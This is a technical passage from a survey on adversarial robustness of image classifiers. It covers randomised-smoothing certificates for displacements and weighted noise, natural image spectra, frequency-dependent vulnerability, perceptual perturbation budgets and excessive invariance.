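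Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2021), in *DeformRS*, describe earlier certification methods for displacement fields as limited to small networks and small datasets. Their own method scales to ImageNet because it treats the network as a black box. It displaces the image at random many times and averages the network's answers, which produces a new, "smoothed" classifier. If the displacements come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change for any extra displacement ψ with

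$$\|\psi\|_2 \le \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here p_A and p_B are the average probabilities of the top answer and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations of a normal distribution.

In the general version, ψ contains the displacement of every pixel, and the limit applies to its ℓ2 norm. With σ of one pixel, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the limit is about 2.3. A single pixel can then move 2.3 pixels if the others stay still. If all 50,176 pixels of a 224×224 image shift equally, each can move only 2.3/224, or about 0.01 pixels. The certificate is therefore weakest for uniform shifts, which are the smoothest displacements. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that it may cover only imperceptible displacements.

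Their other version randomises a few parameters instead of every pixel. A translation has two parameters, a rotation has one, and a general linear stretch combined with a shift has six. With the same σ and probabilities, the certificate for translations covers any shift of up to 2.3 pixels, over 200 times the limit for the general version.

For more flexible fields, they use the lowest k × k cosine components of the horizontal and vertical displacements, which gives 2k² parameters. Low-frequency masks restrict added perturbations in the same way. The choice of k enforces smoothness exactly, and the certificate limits the amplitude.

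Alfarra and colleagues report certified accuracy of 91.8% on CIFAR-10 and 39% on ImageNet for rotations of up to 10° in either direction. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly, with a certificate covering the whole range. An earlier method reached 21.8% on CIFAR-10 for the same rotations, but its proofs are exact, while the newer certificates rely on 100,000 random samples per image and have a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The newer certificates also apply only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network, which Alfarra and colleagues trained on the same kinds of displacement.

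The certificates also assume that the random displacement and the extra one act together on the original image, with a single interpolation. In practice, a displaced photograph would reach the classifier already interpolated, and the random displacements would interpolate it again, adding blur. A rotated photograph would also have lost its corners. For general fields, two successive displacements do not add up to their sum, because the second acts on points that the first has already moved. A guarantee for displaced photographs would have to account for these differences.

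## What natural image statistics rule out

Bounds on displacement are weak for photographs because they contain edges and detail at every scale. This also limits how useful any definition of smoothness can be for added perturbations. Natural scenes share a few statistical regularities, which determine how large a perturbation is relative to the image at each frequency.

### The power law

For *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, Field (1987) photographed six scenes in England and Greece that contained no buildings, roads or other artificial objects. He corrected for the blur of the camera and film, then averaged each spectrum over all directions. The amplitude of the waves that make up the images fell roughly as 1/f, where f is spatial frequency, so their power fell roughly as 1/f². At that rate, a wave at 56 cycles per image has 1/196 of the power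 of a wave at 4 cycles.

Each octave contains about four times as many waves as the one below it, which offsets the fall in power. If the power at frequency q is k/q², and the number of waves near q is proportional to 2πq, the energy between f and 2f is

$$\int_f^{2f}\frac{k}{q^2}\,2\pi q\,dq = 2\pi k\ln 2$$

The result does not depend on f, so every octave has the same energy. Field's images fitted this only roughly, but no octave consistently had more energy than the others.

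Field points out that scale invariance would produce this spectrum. Stepping back from a surface moves its detail to higher frequencies, so if scenes have the same statistics at every viewing distance, no octave can stand out. The spectrum therefore has no gap to serve as a natural cutoff. A fence whose slats make 10 cycles across the image from 5 metres away makes 40 cycles from 20 metres, so a frequency limit of 13.5 cycles allows a perturbation that resembles the near fence but excludes one that resembles the far fence.

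The exponent varies. Ruderman and Bialek, in *Statistics of Natural Images*, took 70 photographs in the woods of New Jersey and found that power fell as 1/f^1.81 over a roughly 300-fold range of frequencies. Photographs of faces have steeper spectra than natural scenes. Field names the night sky and a field of grass as scenes that do not follow the 1/f² rule.

A modest change in the exponent α can change the share of energy in fine detail fivefold. Energy changes by a factor of 2^(2−α) from one octave to the next, so over seven octaves ending at 112 cycles, the top octave has 20% of the energy at α = 1.81, 14% at α = 2 and 4% at α = 2.5.

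Field measured film density, and Ruderman and Bialek took the logarithm of light intensity, whereas a classifier receives pixel values from image files. These files have usually gone through other brightness curves, resizing and compression, so it is safer to measure the spectrum of the test images directly.

### One budget for all frequencies

Random noise has three quarters of its energy in the top octave, and each lower octave has a quarter of the energy of the one above it. An image with a 1/f² spectrum has equal energy in every octave, so the ratio of image energy to noise energy falls by a factor of four with each higher octave.

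The table gives the top five octaves for an example 224-pixel image whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, with the energy split equally among seven octaves. The noise raises or lowers every value by 8/255 at random.

| Octave, in cycles per image | Share of image energy | Share of noise energy | Image energy divided by noise energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 to 112 | 14% | 75% | 12 |
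| 28 to 56 | 14% | 19% | 48 |
| 14 to 28 | 14% | 4.7% | 190 |
| 7 to 14 | 14% | 1.2% | 770 |
| 3.5 to 7 | 14% | 0.3% | 3,100 |

A test with random noise mostly measures a model's tolerance of changes in the top octave of spatial frequency. A model that passes may be ignoring fine detail, so the result is very little evidence of how well it tolerates changes at 5 cycles.

An attacker can put a perturbation's whole ℓ2 budget in one octave. The image in the example has about nine times as much energy in each octave as the perturbation has in total, so the attacker can add a pattern about a third as strong as the image's own content in any one octave. Relative to that content, an ℓ2 budget therefore limits perturbations fairly evenly across octaves.

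Natural images have much less power in each high-frequency wave than in each low-frequency wave. An added wave of fixed ℓ2 size is 14 times as large at 56 cycles as at 4 cycles, relative to the image's own wave at the same frequency. Fourier heat maps use waves of fixed size, so high error rates at high frequencies may partly reflect how little power images have there.

A fixed budget can also erase more of a low-contrast image. If a hazy photograph has a standard deviation of 0.08 instead of 0.25, each octave has a root-mean-square strength of 7.7/255. An ℓ2 budget equivalent to 8/255 per pixel could then erase any one octave. Scaling the budget to the image's spectrum would account for this.

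### Heavy tails and aligned phases

The power spectrum does not show where in the image the energy is. Ruderman and Bialek passed their photographs through a small filter that compares neighbouring pixels. The outputs had an almost exponential distribution, in which extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. In a two-sided exponential distribution, 0.35% of values are more than four standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.006% in a normal distribution. For a 224 × 224 image, that is about 175 pixels instead of 3.

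With exponential tails, the largest 5% of differences account for 42% of the energy (the sum of squares), compared with 28% for a normal distribution. In the hazy photograph, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 would stop an attacker from completely erasing an octave, because the octave's content exceeds the limit at strong edges.

Reducing the resolution does not remove the heavy tails. Ruderman and Bialek averaged images over blocks of up to 32 × 32 pixels, and the distributions of contrast and of gradients kept nearly the same shape. A coarse version of a photograph also has abrupt transitions.

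Ruderman and Bialek removed the heavy tails by subtracting the average of a 5 × 5 neighbourhood from each pixel and dividing by the neighbourhood's standard deviation, which gave a distribution close to normal. This suggests that the heavy tails come largely from mixing calm and busy regions. A perturbation budget that is the same everywhere is large compared with the variation in a clear sky and small compared with the variation in foliage. Image-guided smoothing tries to respect this difference.

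Edges also depend on phase. Broad stripes with sharp edges are a sum of sine waves at odd multiples of a basic frequency, where the wave at n times that frequency has 1/n the amplitude. Their power therefore falls as 1/f², as in the power law. The edges are sharp because all the waves cross their midpoints there. Shifting each wave by a random amount destroys the edges but leaves the power spectrum unchanged.

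A perturbation can have the same spectrum as an average photograph without containing any edges or objects. For example, training on noise that Yin and colleagues matched to fog's average spectrum did not substitute for training on fog itself.

Phase can also indicate the label. Yin and colleagues describe an altered version of MNIST in which the position of one pixel reveals the correct digit. A classifier that learns this shortcut does badly once the pixel is removed. A single pixel has the same flat power spectrum wherever it is, so only its phases indicate the digit.

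Loschky and Larson (2008), in *Localized information is necessary for scene categorization*, studied a similar question in people. They hypothesized that the strengths of an image's waves, without their positions, could help people tell natural scenes from man-made ones but would not help them tell a highway from a street.

Average spectra can also mislead when applied to a single photograph. Ruderman and Bialek stress that scale invariance is a property of their image collection as a whole and need not hold for any particular image. A perturbation that is weak relative to the average spectrum may be easy to see in a photograph with little energy in the perturbation's frequency band.

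### Shadows and moved edges

Many real changes contain both low and high frequencies. Suppose a sharp-edged shadow darkens the right half of a 224-pixel image by half the pixel scale. The low-frequency set of Guo and colleagues at r = 1/8, which goes up to 13.5 cycles per image, can reproduce 98.6% of the shadow's variance, so the shadow looks like a smooth perturbation.

The other 1.4% still has a root-mean-square size of 7.6/255, almost as large as a typical ℓ∞ budget. Next to the boundary, the smooth version differs from the real shadow by about 56/255. A test limited to low frequencies therefore includes the broad darkening but leaves out the edge, which a model might mistake for an object's outline. Such a test leaves out less of a shadow with softer edges.

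A moved edge is harder to approximate because its δ is a thin line, and by the square-root bound for edges, even a short movement makes a fairly large change. Raising the cutoff makes both shadows and moved edges easier to approximate, but it also adds more fine patterns to the set that no shadow or movement would produce.

### Fine detail carries labels

Frequencies above a cutoff can still carry information that helps a classifier, which makes the cutoff harder to justify. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on heavily filtered images. With only high frequencies left, the images looked almost uniformly grey to people until the pixel values were rescaled, but a classifier still reached over 50% accuracy on them. With only very low frequencies left, the images were vague blobs of colour, and accuracy was over 30%. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories would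 give 0.1%.

The experiment shows that low and high frequencies both contain information about the label. It does not show how much an ordinary classifier uses each, because these classifiers were trained on images with some frequencies removed. But ordinary training favors any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it, so nothing in it discourages a classifier from using fine detail.

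A perturbation confined to high frequencies may therefore remove or imitate real evidence about the category. Calling it noise assumes that the model should not use that evidence. That assumption is reasonable if the model should rely only on what people can see, but whether it should is a choice about the model's purpose that image statistics cannot determine.

### The vulnerable frequencies follow the data

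Early defences that used blurring or JPEG compression had some initial success, which encouraged the belief that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that this belief came mostly from experiments on CIFAR-10. They restricted attacks to one of 64 frequencies at a time and compared ResNet-18 classifiers trained on three datasets.

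Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers were most vulnerable at high frequencies, and adversarially trained ones at low frequencies. ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet classifiers were most vulnerable at low to middle frequencies with either kind of training. Maiya and colleagues report similar patterns in the gradients of another architecture (VGG-16), under ℓ2 attacks, and after shrinking the larger images. Shrinking the images is the most important check because, without it, image size alone could explain the difference between the datasets.

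The frequency limits were not exact because the ℓ∞ attacks took signs after masking, which, as Maiya and colleagues acknowledge, lets some of the perturbation leak into other frequencies. The attacks also used a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the other two datasets, so patterns within each dataset are easier to compare than accuracies across datasets.

In another experiment, they randomly dropped frequencies from the training images and tested on complete images. Dropping 90% of the lowest quarter of the frequencies reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Dropping nearly all of the highest quarter had little or no effect except on CIFAR-10.

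Part of this difference may come from how Maiya and colleagues define the bands. They number the frequencies in the order JPEG uses for blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, so the lowest quarter reaches about 0.25 cycles per pixel along each axis. That is 8 cycles per image for a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image and 56 for a 224-pixel ImageNet image. With the 1/f² rule, the lowest quarter would contain about three of the four octaves in the CIFAR-10 image and six of the seven in the ImageNet image. The networks trained on ImageNet therefore lost somewhat more of the image.

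Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, provide stronger evidence that the data are responsible. They measured the margin, which is the ℓ2 size of the smallest perturbation that is built only from a chosen group of cosine waves and changes the network's answer. Margins for MNIST and ImageNet were small at low frequencies and large at high ones, while those for CIFAR-10 were much more even across frequencies.

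Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues then reversed the cosine spectrum of every image, so that the lowest frequencies swapped places with the highest, and trained new networks on the results. For MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins moved to the high frequencies. The architecture and training method stayed the same, so the change must have come from the data. The new margins did not exactly mirror the old ones, so the network may also have some influence.

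They argue that this happens because a network builds its decision boundaries along directions that help it separate the training classes, and barely responds to changes in other directions. In artificial data with 100 dimensions, only one of which separated the classes, the median margin was 2.5 along that direction and 102 in a random three-dimensional subspace at right angles to it.

For a test on real images, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed all frequencies above 7.5 cycles per image along each side from the CIFAR-10 training set. A network trained on the filtered images was almost insensitive to higher frequencies, and its accuracy on ordinary test images was only about 3% lower. A few more epochs of training on filtered images had the same effect on a network already trained on unfiltered ones.

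Training can also change a network's response in frequency bands where the training perturbations had little energy. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, almost all the perturbations' energy was at low frequencies, but the margin increased most at high frequencies. Maiya and colleagues trained networks on one frequency at a time and likewise found that training on middle or high frequencies protected against a fairly broad range. One therefore cannot safely infer which frequencies a model tolerates from those in its training perturbations.

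*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) largely supports the dependence on data, but finds that the model also matters. Classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were sensitive to both low- and high-frequency perturbations, while those for Tiny ImageNet were much more vulnerable to low-frequency ones. Perturbations were more concentrated at low frequencies for models that drew more information from those frequencies.

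*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) still describes the published findings as contradictory and cites evidence that attacks on both low and high frequencies can work better than attacks on only one of them.

Some of the disagreement arises because Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues compared small groups of waves, and the high end of the spectrum has far more such groups than the low end. If the lowest 1/64 of the coefficients have 40% of a gradient's power, as in the earlier example, each has on average 42 times as much power as one of the others, so the margins are smallest at low frequencies. An attack that combines all the other coefficients can still do more damage, because together they have 60% of the power.

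Counting does not fully explain the results for CLIP, which takes large photographs but was far more vulnerable in the middle and upper frequency bands. Testers therefore can't safely assume that encoders trained in other ways are vulnerable at low frequencies because they take large photographs, and have to measure each model's vulnerability in each band.

### Resolution

A frequency band measured at one image size may not apply at another, even for the same scenes. The band that people rely on, between 28 and 56 cycles per image, was measured on photographs at about 224 pixels. A 32-pixel image carries at most 16 cycles, so it contains none of that band. In cycles per pixel, the band is 0.125 to 0.25, which corresponds to 4 to 8 cycles on a 32-pixel image. If both images show the same scene, those waves are seven times as wide relative to the objects, so they correspond to different parts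 of the objects.

Enlarging a 32-pixel image to 224 pixels adds nothing above 16 cycles per image except traces left by interpolation. If a model's training images were all enlarged this way, none would have much content between 28 and 56 cycles. A perturbation in that band would then be a poor test of how the model handles the band in real photographs.

People do not always need this frequency band for recognition. *Tiny images* (Torralba, Fergus and Freeman, 2007) reports that people recognise scenes about as well from 32 × 32 colour images as from images with several megapixels. The human band was measured on a different task, and people may cope better when a band is empty than when it is noisy. A human band measured in one setting is therefore a poor universal cutoff for robustness tests.

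### Where low-frequency definitions work

A low-frequency definition of smoothness is best justified when the model starts with a sharp low-pass filter. The filter removes every frequency above the cutoff, so a test of the frequencies below it covers every perturbation that can affect the model's output. The filter has to be part of the deployed system, and the model has to be trained with it, because ordinary CIFAR-10 networks do badly on filtered images.

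Training on low frequencies lowered accuracy by only about 3% on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST, keeping only the lowest 14 × 14 of the 28 × 28 cosine components did not lower it at all. The result for tiny images suggests that many scene-recognition tasks could also be done without fine detail. For ImageNet, the filter would have to be much milder than the one that left a classifier with just over 30% accuracy, and fine-grained categories such as dog breeds may need more detail than scenes do.

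A low-pass filter also leaves the model exposed to smooth changes. When Yin and colleagues put one in front of a CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy improved on noise and blur but fell on fog and contrast changes. A low-frequency test is especially useful for such a model because its remaining weaknesses are at low frequencies.

The definition also works when the cause of the change is known to be smooth, as with uneven lighting, lens darkening towards the corners of the image, or a slow drift in exposure. The optics then justify the cutoff, and testers can set it using measurements from the actual camera. Sharp shadows and moved objects need separate tests because they change the image abruptly.

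Low frequencies are a sensible place to start searching for attacks on an ordinary ImageNet classifier, because low-frequency attacks need fewer queries. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's small margins at low frequencies. If the search finds nothing, an attack on fine detail may still succeed, particularly against ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers and CLIP.

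## Setting how much change the features should tolerate

A frequency cutoff restricts a perturbation to waves below a certain frequency and sets the same limit for all of them. Shading that hardly anyone would notice therefore gets the same allowance as a conspicuous ripple just below the cutoff. A weighted budget can set a separate limit for each frequency, but it is difficult to decide what to base those limits on.

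### One limit per frequency

Write δ̂(k) for the strength of wave k in the perturbation, and scale the transform so that it preserves ℓ2 size, as Guo and colleagues do with the cosine transform. If s(k) is the limit for wave k, the budget is

$$\sum_k \frac{|\hat\delta(k)|^2}{s(k)^2} \le 1$$

In the earlier notation for weighted budgets, M gives wave k the weight ε²/s(k)², and the ellipsoid extends a distance s(k) along that wave. If every s(k) equals ε, the ellipsoid is the ordinary ℓ2 ball. If s(k) equals ε below a cutoff and shrinks towards zero above it, the ellipsoid flattens into the low-frequency set of Guo and colleagues.

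The waves share this budget. A perturbation that sets each of four waves to half its limit uses the whole budget, since 4 × (½)² = 1. If the perturbation is spread equally over all 150,528 coefficients of a 224 × 224 colour image, each coefficient can reach only 1/388 of its limit.

The alternative is a box, which requires |δ̂(k)| ≤ s(k) for each wave separately, so all the waves can reach their limits at once. The same limits therefore allow very different perturbations under the two rules, and anyone who reports s(k) also has to say which rule applies.

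### The image's own spectrum

One way to set limits is to take them from the image itself. Yoshida and Okuda's Input-Frequency Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation (IFAP) computes a perturbation from the model's gradient, then shapes the perturbation's cosine spectrum to follow an envelope taken from the image's spectrum. Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026) contrasts this with earlier attacks that apply one fixed mask to every image. Yoshida and Okuda tested IFAP on images of house numbers, general objects, and textures such as terrain and fabrics. According to the university, IFAP's images were closer to the originals in structure and texture than those from existing attacks, and they still fooled a wide range of models.

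The perturbations also survived JPEG compression and blurring better. The university attributes this to how well they blend into the image's textures, but their spectrum alone may explain it. On a 224-pixel image, a Gaussian blur with σ = 1 leaves about 70% of the energy of a perturbation whose power falls as 1/f², as it does in natural images, but only 8% of the energy of random noise.

Yoshida and Okuda also introduced Freq_Cossim, a score that measures how closely the shape of the perturbation's spectrum matches that of the image's. Cosine similarity does not change when the perturbation doubles in size, so this score cannot serve as a budget without a separate size limit. A perturbation with a matching spectrum can also still be harmful, since the difference between a photograph of a cat and one of a dog has roughly the spectrum of a photograph.

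Limits based on the image also depend on how the tester groups the waves. Under the 1/f² rule, limits proportional to the strength of single waves halve with each octave. The tester can instead give all the waves in an octave one limit, proportional to the square root of that octave's energy. Because the octaves have equal energy, these limits are all equal and the budget is an ℓ2 ball.

Several studies measure perturbations relative to the image's spectrum but don't use that measure to limit perturbation size. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) divides the change in each cosine coefficient by the coefficient itself and averages the result over 200 CIFAR-10 images. It concludes that all the attacks it tested act mostly at middle and high frequencies. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) uses percentage changes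 in amplitude because image spectra follow a power law.

Dividing by the image's spectrum biases the result toward that conclusion, because natural images have little power in each high-frequency wave. The average ratio is also unstable. If a coefficient's values follow a bell curve centred on zero, the expected ratio is infinite, because a few near-zero coefficients dominate it. Dividing by an average spectrum avoids the instability but not the bias.

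*MANI-Pure* (2025) compares the spectra of clean and attacked images and finds that they match at low and middle frequencies but differ at high ones. A roughly flat perturbation spectrum would produce this pattern, because the image's own power would mask the perturbation except at high frequencies.

An attack can also rescale the image's coefficients instead of adding to them. MUFIA, the attack in *Frequency-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Deep Learning Models against Image Corruptions* (2023), searches for a factor to multiply each cosine coefficient by. Each change is therefore proportional to the coefficient's original value, and a coefficient of zero stays at zero.

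### What people can see

Limits can also be based on human vision. The contrast sensitivity function describes how faint a striped pattern people can detect at each spatial frequency. People detect stripes best at a few cycles per degree of visual angle and less well when the stripes are broader or finer. Setting s(k) in proportion to the detection threshold expresses the budget relative to what people can detect.

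The conversion from cycles per degree to cycles per image depends on the viewing distance. If a photograph spans 10 degrees of the visual field, 4 cycles per degree is 40 cycles per image. From twice as far away, the photograph spans about 5 degrees, and the same sensitivity applies at 20 cycles per image. A visibility budget, unlike a purely numerical one, therefore needs a stated viewing distance and screen size.

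The contrast sensitivity function also helps interpret the visibility results of Sharma and colleagues. The perturbations they could see came from masks that kept the lowest 128 × 128 frequency components or fewer. For a photograph that spans 10 degrees, the 128 × 128 mask reaches 6.4 cycles per degree along each axis, so it covers the range that people see best. It mostly removes the grain that is hardest to see.

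Image-compression research offers ready-made thresholds called just-noticeable differences. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* assigns one to each frequency in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and groups the frequencies into diagonal bands. Its "low" region contains 10 of the 64 frequencies and reaches 42 cycles per image along each axis of a 224-pixel image, about three times the cutoff that Guo and colleagues used at r = 1/8. Waves slower than about 14 cycles per image appear mainly as differences in average brightness between blocks, so one threshold has to cover all of them.

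*Perception Improvement for Free* (2020) also uses just-noticeable differences, but changes the cosine coefficients directly, with no limit on pixel values. It reports generally better visual quality than attacks in pixel space. If an experiment measures thresholds one wave at a time, a box-shaped budget built from them can allow visible perturbations, because many waves can reach their thresholds at once. The ellipsoid is stricter because it limits the waves' combined size.

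Texture complicates the picture because it hides changes, an effect called masking. Zhang and colleagues draw a comparison with digital watermarking, where textured areas and contours can conceal a strong signal but flat areas cannot. A budget can include masking by dividing δ by a map m, which is large where the image is busy, before taking the transform:

$$\sum_k \frac{\big|\widehat{(\delta/m)}(k)\big|^2}{s(k)^2} \le 1$$

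This is still an ellipsoid, because dividing by a fixed map is linear. If m is 1 in the sky and 4 in the foliage, a pattern confined to the foliage can be four times as strong.

Visibility also depends on whether the viewer processes the image, because a perturbation too faint to notice in casual viewing can become obvious afterwards. Zhang and colleagues built a magnifier that exaggerates a possible perturbation in a single image, without needing the original. It revealed patterns from several popular attacks that were hard to see at normal strength.

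### Changes expected in use

If a system's working conditions are known, the limits can be based on measurements of them. Suppose lighting in a warehouse varies in ten slow patterns whose strengths are independent and normally distributed, each with its own variance v(k). An ellipsoid with s(k)² = 18.3 v(k) then contains 95% of the lighting changes. It also allows any single pattern to reach 4.3 standard deviations when the other nine are zero.

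The same method fails when it includes too many waves. For all 150,528 coefficients of a colour image, the ellipsoid that contains 95% of the changes extends about 389 standard deviations along each one. An attacker could change a single wave by that much, which would never occur otherwise. The sum should therefore include only the few patterns that the process varies.

Lighting also multiplies the image instead of adding to it. If a smooth shading g brightens part of the scene, then δ = g·x, which contains the image's edges. A 10% brightening across a black-and-white boundary, for example, makes δ jump by 0.1 there. The budget should therefore apply to g rather than δ.

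Lens blur calls for the opposite weights. In an image 224 pixels wide, blur with σ = 1 reduces the amplitude of the 4-cycle wave by 0.6% and that of the 56-cycle wave by 71%. Under the 1/f rule for amplitudes, the 4-cycle wave starts out 14 times as strong, but the change at 56 cycles is still about eight times as large. An ellipsoid with these limits would also include sharpening and shifted stripes, which lens blur doesn't produce. Since blur has only one parameter, it is simpler to vary σ and test the results directly.

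### Learned perceptual distances

A learned perceptual distance compares images by the features of a trained network. In its simplest form, the squared distance is a weighted sum of squared feature differences. For a small perturbation, this is approximately

$$\delta^\top J^\top W J\,\delta$$

where J holds the slopes of the features with respect to the pixels and W the weights. A limit on this distance is again an ellipsoid, at least for small δ, but its axes change from image to image and need not be waves. It can account for texture, colour and position without a separate rule for each.

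Duhme and colleagues cite work on attacks bounded by such distances. They also describe DAASH, which combines several ℓp attacks with perceptual measures and produces better-looking perturbations even under a pixel norm.

The network used to compute the distance can also be attacked. If J has a direction with a slope near zero, a perturbation along it adds almost nothing to the distance, however visible it is. An attacker who knows the distance function can search for such directions. If the network is oversensitive in another direction, an invisible change can be enough to reach the distance limit.

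Using feature distances to test features is also somewhat circular. If the tested encoder itself supplies the distance, its features move by exactly the budget, so it cannot fail the test. A related network would be insensitive to some of the same changes. A distance fitted to human judgements and built on a different kind of network would be more informative, though human viewers would still need to check it on the perturbations the attack finds.

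### Visible changes and changed answers

The amount of change that people can see differs from the amount that would make the original label wrong. Sharma and colleagues note that their low-frequency perturbations, though visible, did not much change what people saw in the image. In one example, a standing woman still looked like a standing woman. They judged this from example images rather than a viewer study, but it is plausible, since a photograph under a green lamp also looks different and still shows the same object.

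When people's judgements define the right answer, a change that nobody can see cannot alter it. The perturbation budget should therefore be at least as large as the visibility threshold, and usually a good deal larger. Its upper limit is the smallest change that makes a different answer correct.

A model that exceeds the upper limit is wrong in a way that ordinary robustness tests reward. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define this limit for an image x with correct label y as

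$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : \mathcal O(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}$$

Here 𝒪 gives the label that people would assign, and ⊥ means no label fits. If a model keeps its answer for every perturbation of size up to some ε greater than ε*(x), it must ignore at least one change that alters the correct label. They call this excessive invariance.

They tested it on MNIST, where researchers had trained classifiers to withstand very large ℓ∞ perturbations. For each test digit, their automated attack looked for the closest training digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the image towards it without exceeding the perturbation limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled both altered and unaltered digits.

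At a budget of 0.4, people agreed on a new label for 37% of the automated changes and 88% of the handmade ones. Agreement meant that at least 70% of those who saw an image chose the same label. One classifier was certified to label at least 87% of the test set correctly under any perturbation of that size. On 100 automated examples, it matched 96% of the original labels but 63% of the new human labels (60% according to the paper's introduction). On the handmade examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

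The proof behind the certificate was correct. Its premise, that no perturbation of size 0.4 changes the right answer, was false.

Tramèr and colleagues also tested other classifiers on the automated changes that had altered people's labels. At 0.4, an undefended network agreed with people on 51% of these changes, while five robust networks agreed on 8% to 27%. The samples are small, and some of the robust networks were trained for other norms or smaller budgets. But when they trained a series of models with increasing budgets, agreement with people fell as the budget rose, so the pattern does not depend on comparing unrelated defences.

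Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. In their artificial example, one feature with values ±½ defines the correct label, while another with values ±1 happens to match it in the collected data. A classifier that uses only the second feature scores well and keeps its predictions under ℓ∞ noise of 0.99, although noise of just over 0.5 can change the correct label. MNIST has similar shortcuts. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to the digit 8, and noise of 0.4 hardly changes that number.

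Training with small rotations and shifts made the robust models agree with people more often, because it weakened some of these shortcuts. With large budgets, they still did worse than the undefended network.

The same issue arises at ordinary budgets in photographs with small objects. Suppose a distant traffic light covers 16 × 16 pixels of a 224-pixel image and differs from its surroundings by 0.3 in every channel. Erasing it takes an ℓ2 change of 8.3, well below the 12.2 produced by shifting every channel of every pixel by 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues give an ImageNet example in which replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple takes an ℓ2 change of 19.

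Smooth perturbations can still change the right answer. About four fifths of the energy in the traffic-light erasure is below 13.5 cycles per image along each axis, so a blurred version of it passes the low-frequency cutoff. To check a proposed set of limits, a tester can collect edits that change the right answer and compute the weighted sum for each one. If the sum for any edit is below 1, the budget is too large for that image.

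Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that solves the problem for good is as hard as solving the task itself. Such a distance would have to be aligned, meaning that every image is closer to all images with its own label than to any image with another label. With an aligned distance and one labelled example per class, we could classify every image correctly by choosing the closest example. We cannot expect a general-purpose perceptual distance to do this, so the limits have to come from knowledge of the task.

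### Features that serve several tasks

Tramèr and colleagues say that their result concerns classifications and implies nothing about a model's feature layers. They cite other work that found excessively invariant features in many networks without robust training, while in robustly trained networks it was hard to find two images with different labels and nearly the same outputs. The upper limit on how much change an encoder should tolerate therefore needs a separate argument.

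How much change the features should tolerate depends on the tasks that use them. A colour cast is irrelevant to recognising a banana but matters for judging whether it is ripe. An object classifier should ignore blur, but software that checks focus has to detect it. If two images need different answers in some task but have identical features, a system that relies only on those features cannot answer both correctly.

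Nearly identical features cause a milder version of this. Suppose every perturbation in the budget moves the features by at most τ, and a later task computes a score as a weighted sum of the features, with weights w. The score can then change by at most ‖w‖τ. If τ is 0.1 and the task needs the score to change by 1, ‖w‖ must be at least 10. The weights then also amplify any other disturbance of the features along w at least tenfold.

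For a shared encoder, the upper limit at each frequency is therefore the lowest one among all its tasks. With a varied enough list of tasks, little or nothing may remain that every task can ignore. It seems more sensible to ask for gradual movement:

$$\|\varphi(x+\delta)-\varphi(x)\| \le L\,\Big(\sum_k |\hat\delta(k)|^2/s(k)^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

The constant L limits how fast the features can change but does not require them to stay fixed. Which changes can be ignored then depends on the task. This fits the evidence that feature drift and changed answers often do not occur together in vision-language models.

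An encoder that gives every image the same features would pass a test that only sets an upper bound on feature movement. The test therefore also needs a minimum movement for a second set of changes, which at least one task depends on detecting. For example, if shading moves the features by at most 0.05 and swapping the object moves them by at least 0.4, a later classifier can easily tell the two changes apart. If both move the features by 0.05, the encoder may look stable, but its features probably don't contain enough information to identify the object.

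### Certifying a weighted budget

If an attack fails within the ellipsoid, a stronger one might still succeed. Randomised smoothing, which Alfarra and colleagues used to certify robustness to displacements, can rule this out for a smoothed classifier. For added perturbations, the method adds random noise to the pixel values, usually with the same strength in all directions.

Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, extend the guarantee to normally distributed noise with any covariance Σ, provided that the noise has some variance in every direction. If p_A and p_B are the average probabilities of the top answer and the runner-up, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change for any δ with

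$$\sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta} \le \frac12\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into standard deviations. The proof shows that Φ⁻¹ of each average probability changes by at most 1 for every unit of the weighted distance on the left. If p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two values start at 2.33 and −2.33, so they cannot meet until the weighted distance reaches 2.33.

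Noise with its own standard deviation σ(k) for each cosine wave is one such covariance. It gives

$$\sum_k \frac{|\hat\delta(k)|^2}{\sigma(k)^2} \le 2.33^2$$

which is the weighted budget with s(k) = 2.33 σ(k). Eiras and colleagues use noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, for efficiency, but frequency-dependent noise is also cheap. The tester draws each coefficient at random and applies the inverse transform.

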